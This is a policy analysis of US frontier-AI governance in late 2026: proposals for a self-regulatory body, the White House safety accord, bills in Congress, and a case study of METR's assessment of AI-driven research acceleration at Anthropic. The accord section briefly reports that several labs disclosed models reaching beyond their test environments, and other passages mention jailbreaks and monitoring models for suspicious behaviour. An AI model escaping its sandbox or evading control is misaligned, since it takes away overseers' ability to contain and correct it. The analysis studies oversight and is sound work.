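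Foreign models are hard to regulate under any plan. Thomas would stop American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the SRO had certified it. The agency would test open-weight models at public expense, and companies that used an approved one would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would get around this. Kahn raises a harder case, in which a government builds a powerful model for its own military and never needs access to the US market. A foreign lab that uses its best model only for research would not need that access either.

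### Who sets the entry bar

Rivals worry that the largest labs will write rules that suit themselves. Cohere, a smaller AI developer, is among those that have pushed back against the leading companies' proposals. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of complying would not keep many newcomers out. Hassabis would exempt below-frontier models built by startups and universities.

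This is a good answer for companies that train their own frontier models. It is weaker for a company that only runs an open-weight model, because that company hasn't spent billions on training and might have to pay for retesting if the model failed. Who defines the frontier also matters. Thomas gives that decision to the agency because established developers would want to set the boundary to their own advantage. Hassabis and the companies planning the Standards Authority would give it to the body itself. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face the Authority's first evaluations, but they might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

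### Tests that produce secrets

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that no FINRA examination has ever uncovered something that was itself a national security secret, but tests of frontier models soon would. A test showing exactly how a model could break into a power station would be valuable to an attacker, and a body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies. But if the body avoided dangerous subjects, the United States might first learn about a capability from an enemy.

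Google proposes hiring staff with security clearances. Nguyen and colleagues go further and would set the rules for secret information before there is any. Under their plan, a small group of cleared intelligence staff would help testers understand real threats but would not write the tests. The body would publish general ratings, tell each lab its own results in confidence, and classify only the details of dangerous capabilities.

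The same system could work for evidence of acceleration. The public could learn that research was speeding up across the industry, while only the agency would see which lab was ahead and how. The system would need a clear limit on what the body could classify, or outsiders would be no more able to judge the body than they are to judge INPO.

### Testing before the science is ready

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, test results often lack uncertainty estimates, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. They propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single score, and stating openly that early results are provisional.

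Their approach is more honest than a pass mark that nobody can justify, but it has the same weakness as Google's audits, which is that a developer can follow a good process and still build a dangerous model. Continuous monitoring would help more, especially if it covered how a lab uses its own models.

Uncertain science also affects Hassabis's timetable. If tests become compulsory only when they are robust, and testers are always catching up with new models, the voluntary stage could last for years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, expressed a milder version of this concern to Kahn's readers. He understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear plan for making the system mandatory. A statute could set a date for the change and require the supervising agency to publish its reasons before postponing it.

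### Industry money

Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded body with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's record gives critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

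FINRA's 2022 rule on high-risk firms is a more specific example. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA did not apply the "restricted" label to any firm in the rule's first year, although it identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG works for lawyers who bring securities cases, so it may take a harsh view of brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

Thomas's levy would make it harder for one developer to threaten the budget, although funders and developers would still overlap because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models. The SRO would also need sales figures from compute suppliers to calculate the levy, and it could use those figures to check what developers reported about their own compute use.

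Nguyen and colleagues prefer to have industry pay for shared testing equipment and software while research institutes and civil-society groups run the evaluations. None of the industry money would go to the people who define what "safe" means. Funding and access would be part of the same multiyear agreement, so a lab couldn't quietly withdraw one and keep providing the other, and the agreement would cover models the lab had not released. Today developers decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time. Of the proposed changes, guaranteed access to internal models would do the most to help outsiders notice acceleration early. But Nguyen and colleagues do not explain what would make a lab sign, and without a law some labs probably wouldn't.

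### Displacing public rules

The broadest objection is that an industry body could become a reason not to pass laws. Steele makes this case from the history of financial crises in a September article for the Roosevelt Institute. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, is also concerned that AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

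Thomas replies that the SRO would deal only with catastrophic risks and leave matters such as job losses and copyright to others. That describes the design fairly, but Thomas also presents the SRO as part of a political bargain. Companies want federal law to override state AI laws, safety advocates want enforceable rules, and an SRO could give each side something. If Congress overrode the state laws first and the SRO proved weak, the public would have fewer protections than before. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the agency had approved the SRO's main rules and shown that it could enforce them.

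The Cato Institute worries instead that a single powerful body could be federalized, and suggests several smaller ones, each under an agency with existing expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies could keep their tests up to date, but decisions to punish a lab or block a model would stay with the government or take effect only after a quick review. Congress would set deadlines for those reviews and decide whether a developer could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

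Dividing the work this way would probably produce better cyber and biological tests. But accelerating AI progress belongs to neither field, and no existing agency regulates it. Under Cato's plan, it would most naturally fall to CAISI, which would handle questions that cut across fields and set capability thresholds for the whole system. CAISI would then need legal power to demand evidence from inside the labs, which Cato's plan does not specifically give it.

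## What exists in December 2026: the White House accord, the Frontier Model Forum and bills in Congress

None of the FINRA-style plans had produced a working body by early December 2026. Instead, frontier developers had made voluntary promises to the White House, and members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give the job to a new government regulator.

### The four commitments

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with executives from six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

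Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure problems are fixed.
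3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The part about hacking is a response to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

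Because the first commitment covers training, it applies to models that a company hasn't released, which Google's and Hassabis's plans mostly don't cover. But it doesn't mention AI's effect on the speed of research, and the companies don't have to share their findings with outsiders. A company could discover that AI had doubled the pace of its research, report this to its board committee, and do nothing more without breaking its commitments. None of the four commitments concerns the pace of development, although several AI executives had called for a slowdown before the meeting.

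A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Other laws may give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a developer that falsely claimed to have had an audit. The Commerce Department also showed in June that it can get a model taken offline overnight. But the administration has not said that it would respond to a breach of the accord in either way.

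### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates. Trump put a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force in charge of AI policy, and it adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the group then had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA as SEC chairman from 2017 to 2020.

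On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on the following dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. (The White House named SpaceX instead of xAI this time. Musk runs both.)

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls |
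| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check whether it is complying |

Three months from signing an agreement to hiring auditors is faster than FINRA or NERC usually moves. The sequence is odd, though, because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the standards they would check. The board committees may also meet before there is much compliance to review, and the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* presents that meeting only as an aim. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

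The task force also plans a system for developers to report problems to the government. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build it, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The system is supposed to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders have said they won't tolerate late reports, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. The system would be poorly suited to reporting accelerating AI progress, because there may be no single incident to report.

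### What the accord lacks

| | FINRA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Rules | One rulebook, which the SEC approves | Each company writes its own internal standards |
| Examiner | FINRA's staff | A different auditor for each company, if it likes |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | None |
| Appeal | Within FINRA, then to the SEC and a court | None, since nobody issues rulings |
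| Government backstop | The SEC can write rules and punish firms | A task force with no announced power to enforce the accord |

The lack of common rules may matter most at first. Each of the six companies could define an adequate control differently, so outsiders could not compare the results. The regular meetings could eventually produce a shared standard, though antitrust risks would limit what the companies could agree on. Without a common examiner, nobody would see the evidence from all six developers together, so a trend that looked ambiguous at each company could go unnoticed.

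### Who chooses the auditors

Each company hires its own auditor, so it will presumably choose and pay the firm and negotiate what the firm may examine. An auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to go easy on the company. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this part of the accord a critical gap and writes that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Schellman sells AI audits and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the criticism is correct.

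Congress faced the same problem with financial accounts. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, it passed a law that made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor and barred the auditor from selling the company many other services. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private body under the SEC, to inspect audit firms. The AI accord gives independent directors the auditor's reports but not necessarily the choice of auditor, and nobody inspects the auditors. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might certify auditors, but then those companies would help decide who is fit to audit them.

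Even a completely independent auditor might learn little, because auditors under the accord check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and weak controls can pass that test. Responsible Care's outside certification may have achieved little for a similar reason.

### The case for voluntary rules

Trump told reporters that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can deal with people who misuse them. When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House AI task force's recommendations obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Huang argued on commercial grounds that AI companies need to be safe to earn trust.

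Johnson's point about obsolete rules is reasonable, as FINRA's 18-month rule on side jobs shows. Trump's point about complexity is harder to reconcile with the accord, which depends on outsiders inspecting the models' controls. Police and intelligence agencies are also better suited to catching criminals than to finding out that a developer has lost control of its own model.

The signatories disagree with some of the administration about whether more should follow the accord. Its text states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated it as proof that companies had accepted responsibility. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026),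 from the Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is older than the accord and has a narrower role. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing and managing risk, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Its members only partly overlap with the accord's signatories. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, while xAI signed it but did not belong to the Forum as of April.

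In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in frontier models, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A developer that discovers a new way around safeguards, for example, can warn the others before attackers try it on them. NERC's E-ISAC does much the same for utilities, but the law also requires utilities to report certain attacks.

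The Forum can't make members report anything, and it can't inspect their models or fine them for hiding an incident. Members can ignore its guidance or leave. The agreement probably works best for threats that all the developers face, because each gains from the others' warnings. Members have much less reason to share evidence of acceleration, which could reveal their lead to competitors.

### The demand for government standards

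On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for a law under which the government, not AI companies, would set binding safety standards. The letter came from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and its signatories range from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, along with several AI safety groups. They argued that AI incidents and whistleblower accounts over the summer had shown that companies couldn't be trusted to write the rules. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, for more examination of models before internal or external deployment, and for Congress to let states set stricter rules.

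Thirteen days later, Trump and the six companies signed an accord that met none of these demands in full. The letter also seems incompatible with an SRO that lets its members write the rules. Its writers might accept an SRO whose supervising agency approved every rule and could write its own, but they would probably ask why the agency shouldn't do all the regulating itself.

### Senator Warner's bill

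While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Trump's June executive order offered a voluntary 30-day review with no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

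Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and that "independent judges" should have a role. He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

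The worry about concentrated power is fair after the Commerce Department abruptly froze Anthropic's models in June. A judge could stop an agency from punishing a company for political reasons, but judges would need technical help and short deadlines, or a model could be obsolete before they ruled on it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democratic cosponsor, asked whether companies preparing for the biggest stock-market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

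Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Not all Republicans oppose government control. Josh Hawley of Missouri wants compulsory national-security tests before release, and Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies, legally obliging them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, proposed six principles of her own in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee,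 2026).

### The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills

The main House proposal became much stricter over six months. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill would set uniform national standards, with duties that depend on a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

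Trahan published a revised version in November. It would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. It would also leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two proposals from the first week of December that have the same basic structure.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage | Main difference |
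|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Revised in November | The least prescriptive |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Among the two most comprehensive |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |

All three bills give the central role to a government regulator instead of an SRO. They would supply most of what the accord lacks, including common tests and a way to stop a release. But the MONITOR Act's license, like Google's and Hassabis's checks, would apply only at release. To act on acceleration, the regulator would also need access to internal models and to data on how developers use them.

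Congress has shown little sign of moving quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue after the November election. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and must be reintroduced.

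## Anthropic in autumn 2026: who held the evidence of acceleration

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold its safety policy sets for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It made the statement in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned public share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. METR had just spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, so the record of who could see the evidence, and when, is unusually good.

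### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. It covered events up to 15 July and revealed that the company had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less confident of this than before because its models were reaching the top of its best tests (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had substantially accelerated its research, though by a factor of less than 2.

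*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

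METR had raised a related objection in May, in its review of Anthropic's February report. It said the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

### What METR measured

From 12 August to 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models or ask to.

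The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A value of 2 would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

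METR dated unreleased models from when most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People who look only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The benchmarks also cover only well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade, and models are nearing the top scores on many of them. The data are therefore good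 evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that its pace has doubled.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that they saw "signs of life". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

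Access to the evidence changed what informed people believed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's consent. It removed intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

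One serious reason for the redactions is that a detailed account of which methods were working could help rivals go faster, which a safety evaluator wants to avoid. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a given redaction. They also leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

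Anthropic also limited the scope of the assessment. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on that division.

Even so, METR had more freedom in November than in its earlier work. It controlled its own conclusions and could tell readers when they depended on redacted evidence. In September, METR had drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, discloses that Anthropic could veto its publication.

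### The threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Zinner, one of the two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think it is close to building such a model.

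The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which models improve. Under the policy, that means two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Researchers could each produce twice as much without making models improve twice as fast. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

The choice of baseline makes acceleration hard to measure. Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI, and also with the progress it would expect now without that help. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the pace is twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace, so its actual pace is only about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) what it would be today without AI.

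Experts disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the line. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed it by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Anthropic's statements changed over 15 days. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

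The last two statements can both be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic explained that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which record progress only after it happens. Acting on expectations avoids some of this delay.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the decision. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some forecasts but could not publish them. A company that warns investors about a risk in its prospectus is also harder to sue if the risk materializes, which gave Anthropic a reason to declare the threshold met early, though the declaration also invited criticism just before a share sale.

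### What followed under the policy

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy included a commitment to pause. The current version sets out what Anthropic plans to do and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests of its models. Another goal was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it achieved this for its biological-weapons safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before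 it declared the threshold met. The timing supports preparing early, but it also means this measure was not a response to the new evidence.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, delaying its next model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 people to safety work and asked Congress for rules, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

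This was a costly step for a company competing for customers and investors. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause applied to the general release of new advanced models, so it may not have limited their use in research.

### Who knew, and when

The staff column in the table describes the people who assessed acceleration at Anthropic. Other employees may have known less.

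| Date | Staff | Board | METR | Other developers, US agencies and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July: last day the August report covers | Internal scores and monitoring data | Unclear | Some non-public data from earlier reviews | Anthropic's June figures on code and staff surveys |
| 14 August: risk report | The full report | Unclear | Internal data, from 12 August | Research faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
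| 26 October: first prospectus | Newer data and forecasts | At least the warning to investors | Most of the evidence for its assessment | A warning that Anthropic might recognize acceleration late |
| 2 November: first amendment | The same | At least the revised warning | All the evidence for its assessment | The threshold might be imminent |
| 5 November: METR's reports | The same | At least METR's public findings | The same | Progress about twice as fast, without most of the key evidence |
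| 10 November: second amendment | Forecasts behind the decision | At least the decision | The forecasts Anthropic had shared | The decision, without the forecasts |

The entries for the board are based on securities law, which requires a majority of a company's directors to sign its registration statement. Directors had good reason to read it because they can be personally liable for serious errors in it. They may have known much more, and much earlier. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect most of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. These directors are well placed to act on warning signs before the public hears of them, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

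US agencies could read everything in the public column. The SEC may have seen more, because it allows companies to submit draft prospectuses confidentially. METR belongs to a federal AI safety consortium and a California cybersecurity task force, but membership doesn't show that it shared Anthropic's confidential data with either.

If Anthropic did cross the line by 15 July, 16 weeks passed before METR told the public that this was plausible. At twice its old pace, the company would have made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in about seven months.

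Much of the pressure that followed came from outside government. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agreed. Congress could use a subpoena to obtain the redacted evidence without passing a new law. The White House task force met Anthropic and five other developers on 3 December, but the deadlines they agreed on concerned auditors and safety controls, not the speed of research.

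### Reports the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to requiring a US developer to report what happens inside its labs. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. On the three-month schedule, the office would have received at least one summary from Anthropic between mid-July and 10 November.

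That summary did not have to mention a doubling. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Faster research could make all of these more likely, but the definition does not include it. Anthropic considered the risk from automated research low and METR agreed, so Anthropic could honestly have reported a low risk and left out the pace of research. The state also keeps these summaries out of public records.

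SB 53's other reporting duties apply even less well to the evidence. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 15 days, but this duty doesn't cover a gradual trend. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably include Anthropic's wording in August.

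The European Union comes closer to asking developers the right question. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models. The ability to automate AI research is among the capabilities they should consider, and they should also estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk.

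A forecast like the one behind Anthropic's November decision could therefore belong in a European filing. But the code covers what models can do and the harm that could follow, not a company's overall rate of progress. The main report is also due when a model reaches the EU market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research may not trigger one. The AI Office can ask for more information, but only once it knows there is something to ask about.

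US securities law brought the decision into public view. A company selling shares must describe the material risks to investors and correct its prospectus if the facts change before the sale. Anthropic revised its account twice in 15 days. A developer that stays private has no such duty, and even a listed company can usually meet its duty without publishing the measurements behind a warning.

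## Whether an industry body would have acted faster, and in whose interest

Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold by 15 July 2026, but it did not tell investors until 10 November, 118 days later. METR spent 78 of those days inside the company, gathering evidence and trying to interpret it. Like any other regulator, an industry body would have had to get the evidence, agree on what it meant, decide what to do, and make the decision binding.

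### Four routes to a decision

The table lists estimates of how long each task might take, based on the records of FINRA and NERC and on the Commerce Department's freeze of Anthropic's models in June.

| Route | Getting the evidence | Agreeing what it means | Deciding | Making it bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-type rule filing | Days if members already send data, or 11 weeks on METR's example | Ten months of drafting and comments for the rule on side jobs | 45 to 240 days at the agency | On the rule's effective date |
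| NERC-type standard | The same, or three months through an alert | Months of drafting by members' engineers | A members' vote, with the whole project taking eight months at NERC's recent best | Ten weeks for FERC to approve the first winter rules, then 19 months to comply |
| NERC-type alert | Three months for companies to reply | Little agreement needed for a warning | 18 days from board approval to issue | Never |
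| Agency order under an existing power | Slow, unless the agency can demand internal data | Officials decide alone | Overnight | At once |

Suppose METR's assessment of 5 November had started all four routes, and the industry body had a rule ready to publish that day. An agency with the necessary power could have issued an order the next day. An alert could have gone out on 23 November, with replies due by 22 February 2027. The deadline for approving a FINRA-type rule would have fallen between 20 December and 3 July, depending on extensions. A NERC-type standard would not have reached the agency until July, and developers would not have had to comply before the autumn. Anthropic announced its own restrictions on 30 November, before either kind of rule would have taken effect.

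An industry body would have done much better if it had already been receiving Anthropic's data and had an approved rule listing what each level of acceleration required. It could then have started asking questions in July and ordered stronger safeguards without filing anything new.

Agreeing on what the evidence means is probably the hardest task to speed up. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Even figures that look contradictory can fit together. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, while METR found that progress had only doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true:

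1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with √(work × computing power). With no extra computing power, the amount of work must therefore rise by the square of the speedup, or about four- to ninefold.
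3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more work, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra, who did not see the redacted evidence, calls the final figure very uncertain. But a regulator given a figure of 12 from the staff and 2 from the benchmarks could easily conclude that one of them was wrong, and members who wanted to avoid a rule would have good reason to encourage that conclusion.

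### The export controls as a counterexample

The June export controls show that an agency with an existing power can act faster than any industry body. But the Commerce Department did not have to do the slow work of discovering an unreleased model or saying what evidence would justify a freeze. The order also limited who could use the models without limiting how fast Anthropic could build new ones.

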